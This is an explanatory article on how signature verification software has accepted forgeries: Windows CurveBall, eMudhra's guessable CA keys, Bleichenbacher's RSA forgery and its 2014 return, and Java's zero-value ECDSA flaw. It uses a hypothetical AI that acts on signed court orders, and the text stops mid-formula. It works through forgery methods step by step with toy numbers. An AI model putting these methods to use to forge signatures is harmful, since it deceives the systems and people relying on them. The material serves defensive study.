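# Flaws in signature verification software and what they mean for an AI that trusts valid signatures

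## What does software do when it verifies a signature?

A digital signature is a short piece of data, attached to a message, that lets a machine check who sent the message and whether anyone has changed it since. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described the idea in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon followed with RSA, an algorithm that could produce such signatures. Browsers check signatures whenever they open a secure page, and phones check them before installing an update. The software that does this checking has often accepted forgeries.

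Suppose an AI system that manages a company's accounts receives an order to freeze one of them, and the order appears to come from a court. The AI's developers have told it to obey public authorities if their signatures are valid, so it uses a software library to check the signature. The library returns "valid", and the AI freezes the account.

A *verifier* is all the software that helps decide whether a signature is valid, including the parsers (the parts that read file formats), the arithmetic and the certificate checks. If it accepts a court order that the court never signed, that is a *false acceptance*, and an AI that relies on the signature alone will act on a forgery.

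### Keys, hashes and certificates

A signer starts with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. The public key may be shared with anyone. Computing it from the private key is easy, but the scheme depends on the reverse being impractical.

Signing software first computes a *hash* of the message, a short fixed-length fingerprint, and signs that instead of the full text. Changing one digit of an account number produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can find a second document with the same hash as the first.

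Cryptographers describe a signature scheme as three algorithms. One generates keys, one signs messages, and one takes a public key, a message and a signature and outputs "accepted" or "rejected". In 1988, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Rivest set out the accepted standard of security, under which an attacker who knows the public key and can get the signer to sign any other messages they choose must still have only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new one. This is a strong guarantee, but it assumes that the algorithm is given the right public key and message, which a real verifier has to extract from a file.

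The AI has probably never dealt with this court before, so it has no copy of the court's public key. It can get the key from a *certificate*, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, body or website. The organisation that signs the certificate is usually a *certificate authority*, or CA. The verifier must then check the CA's signature with the CA's public key, which may come in another certificate. This *certificate chain* runs from the signer up to a *trust anchor*, a root certificate that the verifier accepts without further proof. Cisco Talos' *Compromised eMudhra intermediate certificates* (2026) describes this as delegation, with root CAs authorizing intermediate CAs to issue certificates within the scope of their authority.

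Whether a signature counts as valid always depends on someone's list of trust anchors. Makers of browsers and operating systems choose most of these lists, and they change them. In November 2026 Google stopped trusting new website certificates under a root belonging to the Indian CA eMudhra, because the company had not convincingly shown that it handled its keys safely. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* sets the cutoff by the date a certificate first entered the public logs. Chrome still trusts a certificate first logged on 16 November but rejects an otherwise identical one first logged on 17 November, although the signature arithmetic is the same for both.

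### The five steps

When the court's file reaches the library, the verifier performs five steps. Programmers have made mistakes in implementing each of these steps in software that people relied on.

The software first parses the file. A signed file holds the text of the order, the signature and some certificates, with markers that show the verifier where each begins and how long it is. File formats tend to be loose about this structure, so a field may appear twice or have a stated length that doesn't match its contents. Two programs can then interpret the same bytes differently, which security researchers call a *parser differential*. If the verifier and the AI interpret the file differently, the verifier can correctly validate a signature for text other than what the AI reads.

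The verifier then hashes the content and tests whether the hash, the signature and the public key satisfy an equation. It should also check that the numbers lie in the permitted range, which some programmers have failed to do. Without this check, a carelessly coded verifier can accept some degenerate values that no signer produced.

A correct equation shows only that the holder of some private key signed. To connect the key to the court, the verifier builds a chain of certificates. It checks that each signature in the chain is valid, that no certificate has expired or been revoked by a CA, and that each issuer was allowed to issue certificates at all and to issue them for this purpose. Windows failed at this stage in 2020, when it accepted forged certificates that matched a trust anchor in some respects but not others.

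The verifier must also establish which content the signer signed, because a signature often covers only part of a file. An XML document might contain an order, a covering note and a routing header, with a signature that refers to one of the three by name. In *signature wrapping*, an attacker moves the signed part elsewhere in the document, where the signature still verifies, and puts new text where the program will look for the order. *Canonicalization* also makes it harder to establish what was signed. It rewrites a document into one standard form before hashing, so that harmless differences in layout do not matter, but the verifier then hashes something slightly different from what arrived.

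Finally, the library returns a result to the program that called it. Libraries report failure in different ways (a "false", a negative number, an error that the caller has to catch), and a programmer who mistakes the convention can write a program that treats a failed check as a success. Some libraries check only the arithmetic and leave the chain to the caller, whose programmer may assume that the library checked both.

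A sound "valid" needs all five steps to go right. An attacker needs one to go wrong, and can choose which.

### The arithmetic on a small curve

Many of today's signatures use elliptic curves. Here, an elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime number, which means dividing each result by the prime and keeping the remainder. Two points on the curve can be added, by a fixed rule, to get a third. Everyone who uses the curve agrees on a starting point G, and adding d copies of G together gives the point dG.

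The private key is the number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG. Repeated doubling makes it quick to compute Q from d, even when d is enormous. Cryptographers consider it impractical to recover d from Q. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, calls this the entire security model and warns that it holds only if d is enormous.

A toy curve makes the procedure concrete. Take y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with G = (5, 1). The multiples of G are:

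| Multiple | Point | Multiple | Point | Multiple | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1G | (5, 1) | 7G | (0, 6) | 13G | (16, 4) |
| 2G | (6, 3) | 8G | (13, 7) | 14G | (9, 1) |
| 3G | (10, 6) | 9G | (7, 6) | 15G | (3, 16) |
| 4G | (3, 1) | 10G | (7, 11) | 16G | (10, 11) |
| 5G | (9, 16) | 11G | (13, 10) | 17G | (6, 14) |
| 6G | (16, 13) | 12G | (0, 11) | 18G | (5, 16) |

The next multiple, 19G, is a special "zero" point, and after it the list repeats. G therefore has order 19, and calculations with multiples of G work modulo 19.

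Let the court's private key be d = 7. Its public key is Q = 7G = (0, 6). Suppose the order it wants to sign has the hash e = 4. The standard signature algorithm for these curves, ECDSA, works as follows:

1. The signer picks a fresh secret number, the nonce. Here it is k = 3.
2. The signer computes kG = 3G = (10, 6) and keeps the x-coordinate, so r = 10.
3. The signer computes s = (e + rd)/k modulo 19. The top is 4 + 70 = 74, which leaves 17. Dividing by 3 modulo 19 means multiplying by 13, because 3 × 13 = 39 leaves 1. That gives 221, which leaves 12, so s = 12.

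The signature is the pair (10, 12). The verifier knows e, r, s and Q, but neither d nor k. It computes the point

(e/s)G + (r/s)Q

and accepts if the x-coordinate equals r. (On a real curve the x-coordinate can exceed the order of G, so the verifier reduces it modulo the order first.) Dividing by 12 modulo 19 means multiplying by 8, so e/s = 32, which leaves 13, and r/s = 80, which leaves 4. The verifier needs 13G + 4Q. From the table 13G is (16, 4), and 4Q is 28G, which is the same as 9G, or (7, 6). Their sum is 22G = 3G = (10, 6). The x-coordinate is 10, which equals r, and the signature verifies.

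The check works because Q = dG, so the verifier's point equals ((e + rd)/s)G. The signer chose s so that this fraction equals k, which means the verifier computes kG without learning k.

Suppose someone alters the order so that its hash becomes 5. The verifier computes 2G + 9G = 11G = (13, 10) and rejects the signature because the x-coordinate is 13, not 10. A hash of 8 would also pass, because 16G has the same x-coordinate as 3G. A full-sized curve also has a second passing value, but no outsider could find a document with that hash.

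The nonce needs as much protection as the key, because anyone who learns that k was 3 can rearrange the formula for s to get the key, d = (sk − e)/r = 7.

### Correct verifiers and bad keys

Anyone can read down the toy key's table to (0, 6) and learn that d is 7. No verifier can defend against that, which is one reason to distinguish verifier flaws from two other kinds of failure. First, the mathematics can break if someone finds a fast way to compute d from Q or to make two documents share a hash, as researchers did with the old hash function MD5. Second, the key can be bad because a thief copied it or the signer generated it carelessly. In either case, even a verifier with no bugs will accept forgeries.

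eMudhra provided an unusually pure case in October 2026. A researcher who goes by the name Wayne was running a check against a shared database of CA certificates when eight of the company's intermediate certificates turned out to have guessable private keys. Wayne proved it by signing a message with every one of them, as Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reported. The certificates led up to roots that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all trusted.

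The keys used a standard curve called P-384, where d should be a random 384-bit number, with roughly 10¹¹⁵ possibilities. eMudhra's eight values of d were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Helme recovered all of them on a laptop in under a second with the method that breaks the toy curve, computing G, 2G, 3G and so on until the result matched the certificate. This takes at most 255 steps for a number below 256.

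The public key, 4G, is a valid point on P-384, and Helme notes that the certificates pass every structural check. Verification as cryptographers define it doesn't test whether the private key is easy to guess. A correct verifier would therefore accept a certificate for any website if someone had signed it with the private key 4.

The fault went back to 30 April 2025, when eMudhra held a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA creates its keys. According to Cisco Talos, one step produced a second set of weak keys, and eMudhra mistakenly used them for eight of the 24 intermediates it was creating. The company said the error went unnoticed for 18 months and through two independent audits (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*).

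Google and Mozilla blocked the certificates the same day Wayne spoke up, and eMudhra revoked them on 18 October. Chrome already had some protection because it requires website certificates to appear in public logs, and no website certificate from these CAs had ever appeared in one.

Software other than browsers was much worse off. Helme points out that most of it, including curl, git and anything written in Python, Go or Java, by default trusts a list of roots on disk and checks neither revocation nor the logs. An AI agent that fetches its orders with a script is this kind of program. Each affected program needed its own repair. The Go team released new versions with a built-in blocklist of the eight bad keys, and Apple fixed the command-line tools in macOS only on 9 November. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that the original certificates would not expire until April 2040,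 so an outdated program could keep trusting them for a long time.

Six of the eight keys were for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. An attacker who could redirect such an agent's traffic could have used one to pose as a ministry's website and serve the agent any order. Forging a signature on the order itself would have been harder. The other two keys were for signing software, and a verifier that checks the purpose of each certificate should reject both TLS and software-signing certificates on a court document.

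It is hard to say whether anyone abused the keys. Cisco Talos had seen no malicious use by 21 October, and eMudhra's report of 10 November lists no known misuse, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare looked for attempted exploitation, and AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026) gives its count for a single week. Some of those connection attempts may well have come from curious researchers. It may be impossible to know whether anyone abused the keys in the year and a half before the discovery, because an attacker could have worked them out from public certificates without breaking in anywhere.

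In November eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates, although their keys were not weak. Copies of the keys had passed through the memory of an ordinary Python program, outside the protected hardware meant to hold them, and the company could not show that it had followed its own rules. The intermediates' signatures were still mathematically valid, since a signature contains no information about how its signer protected the key.

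### Authentic and authorized

If the keys are strong and secret and the verifier has no bugs, a court order that verifies as "valid" is *authentic*, meaning that someone with the court's private key signed this exact content and the certificates passed their checks.

A valid signature does not show that an order is *authorized*. If a family court judge used a genuine key to sign an order shutting down a power station, every correct verifier would return "valid". A certificate ties a key to a name but does not normally list what the holder may command, and no step in verification compares the order with the law. The signature would also verify if a minister signed an unlawful demand, or if an official signed under threat or for a bribe.

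Judges do not always know what they have signed. The signing program works on a hash, which means nothing to a human reader, and malicious software on a judge's computer can display one order while submitting another for signature.

An old order passes signature verification just as a new one does. If the court froze an account last year and has since released it, anyone who kept the original file can send it again, and its signature will still verify. To catch this, the AI needs a date or serial number inside the signed text and a record of the orders it has already carried out.

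## How did Windows come to accept forged certificates in 2020?

In January 2020 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows that let attackers forge certificates under a trusted root without stealing a key or breaking the underlying mathematics. Security researchers call it CurveBall, and its public vulnerability number is CVE-2020-0601. CurveBall worked against strong keys because the verifier was faulty, whereas a forgery made with one of eMudhra's weak keys would pass even a correct verifier. The mistake was in crypt32.dll, the library that checks certificate chains for Windows and much of the software that runs on it.

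### A root that brings its own curve

In the equation Q = dG, the starting point G is also called the generator. With a different generator, the same Q has a different private key. Normally this doesn't matter, because a certificate names a standard curve, such as P-384, and the verifier looks up the generator. But the certificate format also lets an issuer write out the whole curve, including the prime, the coefficients of the curve's equation and the generator. Trend Micro's *A Technical Analysis of CurveBall (CVE-2020-0601)* explains that CurveBall depended on this option.

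Windows 10 accepted both types of certificate. When a chain ended in a root certificate that the sender had supplied, the library looked for a trusted root with the same public key. If it found one, it treated the two as the same certificate without comparing their generators.

Someone who wants to sign as a trusted root normally faces the equation dG = Q with G and Q fixed, and finding d is impractical. An attacker who can choose the generator has a much easier problem. They pick any private key d′ and set

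G′ = Q/d′

where dividing by d′ means multiplying by its inverse modulo the order of G. Then d′G′ = Q, so d′ is a working private key for the trusted root's public key, provided that the verifier uses G′. The attacker never learns the real private key and doesn't need it.

Suppose a trusted root has the public key Q = (0, 6) on the same toy curve. The attacker picks d′ = 2. Halving modulo 19 means multiplying by 10, so G′ = 10Q. The attacker can compute this by adding copies of Q, without knowing that the real private key is 7. Since Q = 7G, G′ is 70G = 13G, which the table lists as (16, 4). Twice G′ is 26G = 7G = (0, 6), the trusted key.

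The attacker can now sign a certificate that assigns their own public key to the court. Suppose its hash is 5. With the nonce k = 4, the attacker gets kG′ = 52G = 14G = (9, 1), so r = 9. Then s = (5 + 9 × 2)/4 = 23/4, which is 4/4 = 1 modulo 19. A verifier that uses G′ computes 5G′ + 9Q = 8G + 6G = 14G, whose x-coordinate equals r, so it accepts the signature. With the real generator, it would compute 5G + 9Q = 5G + 6G = 11G = (13, 10) and reject the signature.

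Trail of Bits' *Exploiting the Windows CryptoAPI Vulnerability* (2020) shows that the trick would work equally well against DSA, an older signature algorithm that uses ordinary integers instead of elliptic curves, if the verifier skipped the same comparison.

Cryptographers had known about this since 2004, when Serge Vaudenay's *Digital Signature Schemes with Domain Parameters* gave the same formula for G′, along with the simplest case, d′ = 1, where the attacker uses Q itself as the generator. The US signature standard also told verifiers to get assurance that the curve parameters were valid, as Kudelski Security's *How not to break your ECDSA* (2017) noted. But checking validity alone would not have stopped the attack. The test that Vaudenay examined checks, among other things, that the generator lies on the curve and has the right order, and G′ passes because it is a valid generator, though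 not the one the signer used.

One of Vaudenay's remedies was to have the certificate authority certify the parameters and the public key together. A trusted root certificate already binds the two, but Windows lost that protection by comparing only the key.

### The path through the library

Trend Micro compared the library before and after the patch and traced what happened when PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, fetched a web page. In an attack, the server sends a certificate for the website and a forged root that contains the trusted key Q and the generator G′. The unpatched library handled them as follows:

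1. It put both certificates in a temporary store and looked there for the issuer of the website's certificate. It found the forged root, whose name matched.
2. Root certificates sign themselves, so it checked the forged root's signature on itself. It used the generator written in that certificate, G′, and the signature passed.
3. It checked the forged root's signature on the website's certificate, again with G′. This passed too, and the library set a flag to record that it had done the check.
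4. It searched the Windows store of trusted certificates for one whose public key had the same MD5 hash as the forged root's. It found the real root.
5. Because of the flag, it did not verify the website's certificate again with the real root. It only compared the hashes of the two public keys, which matched.
6. It checked expiry dates and revocation, and reported a valid chain.

The signature checks in steps 2 and 3 were correct for the generator they used. The library's mistake was to verify a signature with one certificate and then treat the result as if it applied to another.

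MD5 is a broken hash function, but its weaknesses did not cause this match. The two public keys were identical, so any hash function would have matched them.

Published accounts differ on the role of the certificate cache, where the library keeps certificates it has already handled. According to Trail of Bits, Windows checked the parameters of most certificates but skipped this check for a root whose public key matched one in the cache. Kudelski Security (2020) described a match on both public key and serial number, and said the machine must have loaded the real root at least once. According to Trend Micro, the decisive match was in the trusted store, and the cache held objects that the library created along the way. All three agree that the library failed to compare the generator. The need for a cached root probably gave little protection, because most machines would already have encountered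 the common ones.

Microsoft's patch compares the parameters as well as the key. If they differ, the library verifies the website's certificate again with the real root's parameters, and the forged signature fails. The patch also makes Windows record suspected attempts to exploit the flaw in its event log.

### What an attacker could forge

The flaw affected Windows 10, Windows Server 2016 and Windows Server 2019. GCVE's *CVE-2020-0601* (2020) lists affected versions going back to the original 2015 release of Windows 10, so the flaw had probably been there for more than four years. Will Dormann's *Microsoft Windows CryptoAPI fails to properly validate ECC certificate chains* (2020) warned that other companies' programs were also vulnerable if they called the Windows function that builds certificate chains. Some needed their own updates, including Chrome and packages of the Go programming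 language, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2020-0601*.

The US National Security Agency's advisory *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020) lists secure web connections, signed files and emails, and signed programs as examples of what an attacker could fake. The researcher Benjamin Delpy demonstrated forged signatures on emails and Word macros, according to Crowe's *A Look at CurveBall, the CryptoAPI Spoofing Vulnerability*. A court order sent as a signed file would have been just as easy to forge if the program checking it relied on Windows.

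To impersonate a website, an attacker also had to redirect the victim's traffic. Kudelski Security concluded from this that the flaw suited governments more than amateurs or ransomware gangs. That seems right for websites but seems to understate the risk from files, because anyone can email a forged document without controlling a network. Bojan Zdrnja (2020), in *Summing up CVE-2020-0601, or the Let's Decrypt vulnerability*, considered forged programs the more critical problem, since a lot of security software doesn't inspect a program that has a correct signature.

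Some software was safe. Dormann notes that Windows 8.1 and earlier versions never trusted the forged certificates, because they did not support elliptic-curve keys with their own parameters. Firefox checks certificates with its own code, which did not have the bug. Windows Update was safe because Microsoft signed updates with RSA, whose keys have no separate generator to replace, and built the expected certificate chain into the update program. Kudelski Security traces these precautions to an earlier attack in which the Flame malware used a fraudulent Microsoft certificate to spread through Windows Update.

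Chrome was only partly protected. It used the Windows library but also checked that website certificates appeared in the public logs, where a forged one would be missing. Google applied this check only to certificates issued after 1 May 2018, so Chrome accepted a forged certificate that Zdrnja had dated 24 March 2018. Google added further checks on 16 January.

Neal Ziring, in *A Very Important Patch Tuesday*, wrote for the NSA that the technology and standards were sound and that only one implementation needed repair. Firefox supports this view, since it read the same certificates and did not make the mistake. But the standards gave programmers an unnecessary opportunity to make it by letting certificates spell out their own curves. Trail of Bits says that experts had known for years that this was a bad idea, and older versions of Windows were safe because they lacked the feature. The cryptographic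 library Botan contained a shortcut similar to Microsoft's.

### Two days from patch to public exploit

The NSA found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft. TechRadar's *Windows 10 security bug leaves your PC vulnerable to attack* describes this as the first time the agency had publicly taken credit for discovering a software vulnerability. ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020) recounts that on 13 January, the day before the flaw was disclosed, Dormann of the CERT Coordination Center publicly shared a hunch that the coming updates mattered more than most.

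Microsoft released the patch on 14 January. Its *January 2020 Security Updates* (2020) rates the flaw "Important", one step below the company's top rating, while the NSA called it critical and expected attack tools to spread quickly. For organisations that couldn't patch at once, the agency suggested routing web traffic through proxies that checked certificates with software other than Windows.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive, *ED 20-02*, to civilian federal agencies. It required a first status report by 17 January and patches on all affected machines by 29 January. It also advised agencies to disconnect any machine they couldn't patch in time from their networks.

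Neither Microsoft nor the NSA explained how the flaw worked, but the NSA told defenders to suspect certificates with written-out curve parameters that only partly matched a standard curve, especially if they contained a trusted certificate's public key. Kudelski Security quotes this warning as the clue that led its researchers to the attack, which they reproduced in about 50 lines of Python and published.

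On 15 January, researcher Saleem Rashid posted a video in which Microsoft's Edge browser displayed a prank music video at what appeared to be github.com, with a certificate that Edge accepted as valid. Sophos reported that a later picture showed Chrome doing the same for nsa.gov. By 16 January, exploit code was public. An organisation that took the full ten working days CISA allowed would have spent most of them exposed to a published attack.

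Zdrnja found that a program with a fake signature still started on a patched machine, because Windows doesn't check signatures every time a program starts. Windows only added an entry to the event log. When the same program asked for administrator rights, the patched machine warned that the publisher was unknown, while an unpatched one displayed whatever name the forger had chosen.

### The record of exploitation

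On the day of the patch, Microsoft and the NSA said they had no evidence of attacks, according to ITPro's *NSA hands serious flaw to Microsoft rather than use it*, and CISA knew of none either. But an earlier attack could easily have gone unnoticed, because Windows had no log entry for such forgeries until the patch added one.

Nine months later the flaw appeared in the NSA's *Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Publicly Known Vulnerabilities* (2020). The advisory first describes its 25 vulnerabilities as "recently leveraged, or scanned-for" by Chinese state hackers, but further down the same page it describes them all as being in active use. In its announcement of the list, the NSA wrote "exploiting or targeting". The advisory does not specify whether hackers used CurveBall to break into machines or only looked for vulnerable ones. It names no victim and describes no forged certificate.

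CISA added CurveBall to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 3 November 2021, the day the catalogue opened, so the date doesn't indicate when an attack took place. GCVE, which collects vulnerability records, repeats the listing as a sign of successful exploitation with 80% confidence and lists ransomware use as unknown. These entries give no details of an attack. Someone probably used CurveBall, since two US agencies put it on such lists, but the public record doesn't show who did it, against whom or how often.

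### The same library and a second shortcut

The NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported another flaw in crypt32.dll, CVE-2022-34689, to Microsoft. The company patched it in August 2022 without mentioning it in the release notes and announced it only in October, as Dark Reading's *Researchers Pioneer PoC Exploit for NSA-Reported Bug in Windows CryptoAPI* reports. Tomer Peled and Yoni Rozenshein of the internet company Akamai then worked out the mechanism, and this account follows their *Exploiting a Critical Spoofing Vulnerability in Windows CryptoAPI* (2023).

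A program can have the library cache certificates, such as those of websites, that the library has already verified. The library looked up cached certificates by their MD5 thumbprint, a hash of the entire certificate. When a new certificate had the same thumbprint as a cached one, the library treated the two as identical and skipped the remaining checks. It then used the public key from the new certificate, not from the one it had verified.

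Even with MD5, nobody can practically build a certificate to match a given thumbprint. But an attacker can take two different texts, A and B, and compute extra blocks C and D so that A followed by C has the same hash as B followed by D. Adding the same ending to both keeps the hashes equal. The attacker must therefore alter both certificates, which should break the genuine one's signature.

Peled and Rozenshein got around that because a CA's signature covers only the main body of a certificate, whereas the thumbprint covers every byte. They placed the extra blocks in a field outside the body that should be empty for RSA signatures and whose contents Windows ignored. The altered genuine certificate still verified, so Windows cached it. Windows then accepted a forged certificate with the same thumbprint and the attacker's public key, although the forged certificate's own signature would have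 failed if checked.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on Chrome 48, which was already years old. The cache is off by default, and the only vulnerable programs they found were old versions of Chrome and other browsers built on the same code. Fewer than 1% of the data-centre machines visible to them had the patch by January 2023, but an unpatched machine was at risk only if it also ran a program that used the cache.

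In both flaws, the library compared one value and then relied on another. In CurveBall, the 2020 flaw, it compared the public key but relied on the sender's generator, while in 2022 it compared an MD5 thumbprint but relied on the sender's public key. Replacing MD5 with a modern hash function would have prevented only the 2022 attack, because the public keys that Windows compared in CurveBall really were identical.

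Comparing everything the verifier will use prevents both. The 2022 patch does this by comparing the two certificates byte for byte. The verifier could also use a match only to find the trusted copy, then take the key and the generator from that copy, so that it never uses the values in an attacker's lookalike. Microsoft's 2020 patch did something close to this for root certificates by using the real root's parameters, but the shortcut in the other cache stayed in the library for another two and a half years.

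## How can the arithmetic accept a signature that nobody made?

In CurveBall, the 2020 Windows flaw, the library checked the right equation with the wrong generator. The equation can also let a forgery through if the code around it omits a test, so that the verifier reports "valid" although nobody used the private key. The missing test is often a line or two long, and in several of the cases below the published standard already required it.

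### Cubes that begin with the right digits

RSA uses ordinary whole numbers instead of curves. The public key is a small exponent and a very large number, the modulus, which is the product of two secret primes. Suppose the exponent is 3. The verifier cubes the signature, divides by the modulus and keeps the remainder, which should be the message's hash in a standard layout. Anyone can run this check, but finding a number whose cube leaves a chosen remainder is impractical without the primes.

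But if the cube is smaller than the modulus, the division leaves it unchanged. A forger who finds a perfect cube with the right layout can easily take its ordinary cube root and use that as the signature.

The layout should make this almost impossible. It fills the full width of the modulus with two fixed bytes, a long run of identical padding bytes, a zero byte, a label that names the hash function, and the hash at the far right. This fixes every digit in advance, and the resulting number is almost never a perfect cube.

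At a conference in August 2006, the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some verifiers did not check every digit. They read from the left, skipped the padding, found the label and took the hash that followed it, without checking that the hash was at the right-hand end. A forger could therefore shorten the padding, move the hash to the left and fill the remaining space with anything.

A decimal example shows why this is enough. Let 12345 stand for the padding, label and hash, and suppose the forger can choose the ten digits after it. The cube root of 123,450,000,000,000 is about 49,792.5, so the forger rounds up to 49,793. Its cube is 123,453,918,480,257, which begins with 12345, so a verifier that ignores the last ten digits accepts it. Cubes of this size are about 7.4 billion apart, and ten free digits cover a range of 10 billion, so at least one cube always falls within that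 range.

Finney (2006), in *Bleichenbacher's RSA signature forgery based on implementation error*, passed the real numbers on to other programmers. Bleichenbacher's example used a 3,072-bit key and placed the hash 2,072 bits from the right. Let D be the 288-bit number made up of the zero byte, the label and the hash, and let M = 2²⁸⁸ − D. The careless verifier accepts any number of the form

2³⁰⁵⁷ − M × 2²⁰⁷² + (anything positive and below 2²⁰⁷²)

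The forger adjusts the message slightly, if necessary, so that M is divisible by 3, then uses the signature 2¹⁰¹⁹ − M × 2³⁴/3. The first two terms of its cube are exactly 2³⁰⁵⁷ − M × 2²⁰⁷². The other two add up to a positive number below 2²⁰⁷², so they affect only the part that the verifier ignores. A forger could do all of this by hand except for computing the hash.

Certificate authorities (CAs) rarely used keys that large. Kühn, Pyshkin and colleagues adapted the attack to ordinary 1,024-bit keys in *Variants of Bleichenbacher's Low-Exponent Attack on PKCS#1 RSA Signatures*. These keys leave less free space than the gap between neighbouring cubes, so only about one attempt in 130,000 works. The researchers kept adding one second to the forged certificate's expiry date, which changed its hash, until a cube fitted. This took two to three minutes on a laptop of the time. Affected versions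 of Firefox, Opera and Konqueror trusted CA certificates with exponent 3, so a forger could have issued certificates in those CAs' names.

Most RSA keys use the exponent 65,537 instead. The trick fails against them because even 2 raised to that power is far larger than any modulus in use. Bleichenbacher recommended that people stop using exponent 3. As Finney pointed out, signers with sound software still depend on the software of whoever checks their signatures.

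### The return of the forgery in 2014

Verifiers stopped the original forgery by checking for extra bytes after the hash, but the label also had room for them. It has an optional field for the hash function's parameters, which should be empty for all the usual functions. Some verifiers ignored the field's contents, so a forger could leave the hash at the right-hand end and put the free digits in the middle.

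The cube must now have the right ending as well as the right beginning. This is not much harder, because the last digits of a cube depend only on the last digits of its root. Suppose the cube must begin with 12345 and end with 47. The forger already has 49793 for the beginning, and 63 works for the ending because its cube is 250,047. Joined together, they give 4,979,363, whose cube is 123,458,604,497,530,385,147. Kühn and colleagues did the same in binary and produced signatures accepted by a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library.

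In September 2014 researchers found similar free space in NSS, Mozilla's cryptographic library, which Chrome also used on most platforms. ImperialViolet's *PKCS#1 signature validation* (2014) recounts that Antoine Delignat-Lavaud first noticed a lax check on the parameter field, which NSS only required to be at most two bytes long. This drew attention to the code, and Brian Smith then found a worse problem in how the library read lengths.

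The file format allows a program to write a length with many more bytes than it needs. NSS read these bytes into a variable that could hold only the last four or eight, and it discarded the earlier ones without reporting an error. Similarly, a four-digit decimal counter would store 7,391,640,020 as 0020, or 20. The forger could therefore write the correct length in the last few bytes and put anything in the bytes before them.

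A team at Intel Security found the flaw independently and, according to SecurityWeek, named it BERserk because the Basic Encoding Rules (BER) permit these overlong lengths. CERT/CC warned in *Mozilla Network Security Services (NSS) fails to properly verify RSA signatures* (2014) that attackers could use the flaw to forge website certificates if the signing key had a low exponent such as 3.

A verifier doesn't need to parse this layout. It has already hashed the message, so it can build the one correct block itself and compare every byte with the block recovered from the signature. When OpenSSL switched to this method in 2016, its programmers noted that the RSA standard already prescribed it. Finney explained in *Why the exponent 3 error happened* that the email encryption programs PGP and GnuPG had escaped the 2006 attack because they could compare the label with a fixed string instead of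 parsing it. NSS now builds two blocks and accepts a match with either, because its programmers worried that some signers omit the empty parameter field.

Variants of the 2006 flaw continued to appear after 2014. *Bleichenbacher'06 signature forgery in python-rsa* describes one that Valsorda found in a Python library with more than 100,000 downloads a day. In 2022 the JavaScript library node-forge needed a fix for a related flaw, and the notes in Debian's *CVE-2022-24773.patch* refer to Finney's 2006 message.

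### Two zeros

Forging an RSA signature takes some calculation, but in 2022 an attacker could forge an ECDSA signature that Java would accept by setting both of its numbers, r and s, to zero. A verifier should first reject any signature in which r or s is zero or at least as large as the order of the generator. Java's developers left out this check when they rewrote their elliptic-curve code for version 15. Madden (2022) showed in *Psychic Signatures in Java* that r = s = 0 then passed for every message and every public key, a flaw listed as CVE-2022-21449.

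The verifier computes (e/s)G + (r/s)Q and compares the x-coordinate with r. To divide by s, the program multiplies by the inverse of s, which it finds by raising s to a fixed power, two less than the order of G. On the toy curve, where G has order 19, that power is 17. For s = 12 this gives the right answer, because 12¹⁷ is 8 modulo 19, and 8 is the inverse of 12. Zero has no inverse, but 0¹⁷ is 0, so the program continues instead of stopping with a division-by-zero error.

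Both fractions are then zero, so the verifier computes 0G + 0Q, which is the "zero" point. That point has no x-coordinate, but Java's code used 0 as its x-coordinate, which equals r. The message's hash and the public key no longer affect the result.

Verifiers are also supposed to reject a signature if the computed point is the zero point. This second test should have caught the forgery, but Java omitted it too. Checking only for 0 would not be enough, since 19 also counts as zero modulo 19. Feisty Duck's *Two Zeros Bypass Java's ECDSA Signature Check* reports that Madden later described other values that got past the check.

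Suppose the AI that manages a company's accounts checked court orders with an unpatched Java 17. A forger could write an order, attach the court's real certificate and add 64 zero bytes as the signature. The certificate chain would pass every check because all the certificates in it would be genuine.

Oracle, which maintains Java, rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10. Madden's employer, the identity-software company ForgeRock, rated it 10. Oracle's score counted harm only to integrity, not to confidentiality or availability, but integrity is what a program needs when it acts on instructions. Madden reported the problem on 11 November 2021, and Oracle released the fix on 19 April 2022. OpenJDK (2022) lists versions 15, 17 and 18 as affected.

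Other programmers had left out the same test. Three days before Madden's report, Bottinelli's *Technical Advisory* (2021) disclosed that anyone could forge signatures that Stark Bank's ECDSA libraries for Python, Java, .NET, Elixir and Node would accept. A small set of programs called ecdsautils also accepted a signature made up entirely of zeros. NVD's *CVE-2022-24884* adds that requiring signatures from several keys did not help, because the same zeros passed for each key. A rule that two judges must sign an order would fail in the same way if one faulty library checked both signatures.

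Madden ran Java 17 against Project Wycheproof, a free collection of test cases for known signature flaws, and found the bug immediately. Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) describes a similar test of elliptic, a JavaScript library. The library's code for EdDSA, a newer family of signature algorithms, did not check that one of the numbers in a signature was below the order. Someone with a genuine signature could add the order to that number and get a different signature that also passed. This is less serious than the Java flaw because the signer did approve the message, but one program could accept the altered signature while another rejected it. The library's ECDSA code could also reject genuine signatures when the hash began with several zero bytes.

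The two zeros turned up again in 2026 in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library common in small devices. The code concerned a less familiar scheme, ECCSI, which ties a signature to an identity without a conventional certificate. Its verifier computes

J = s(hG + rY)

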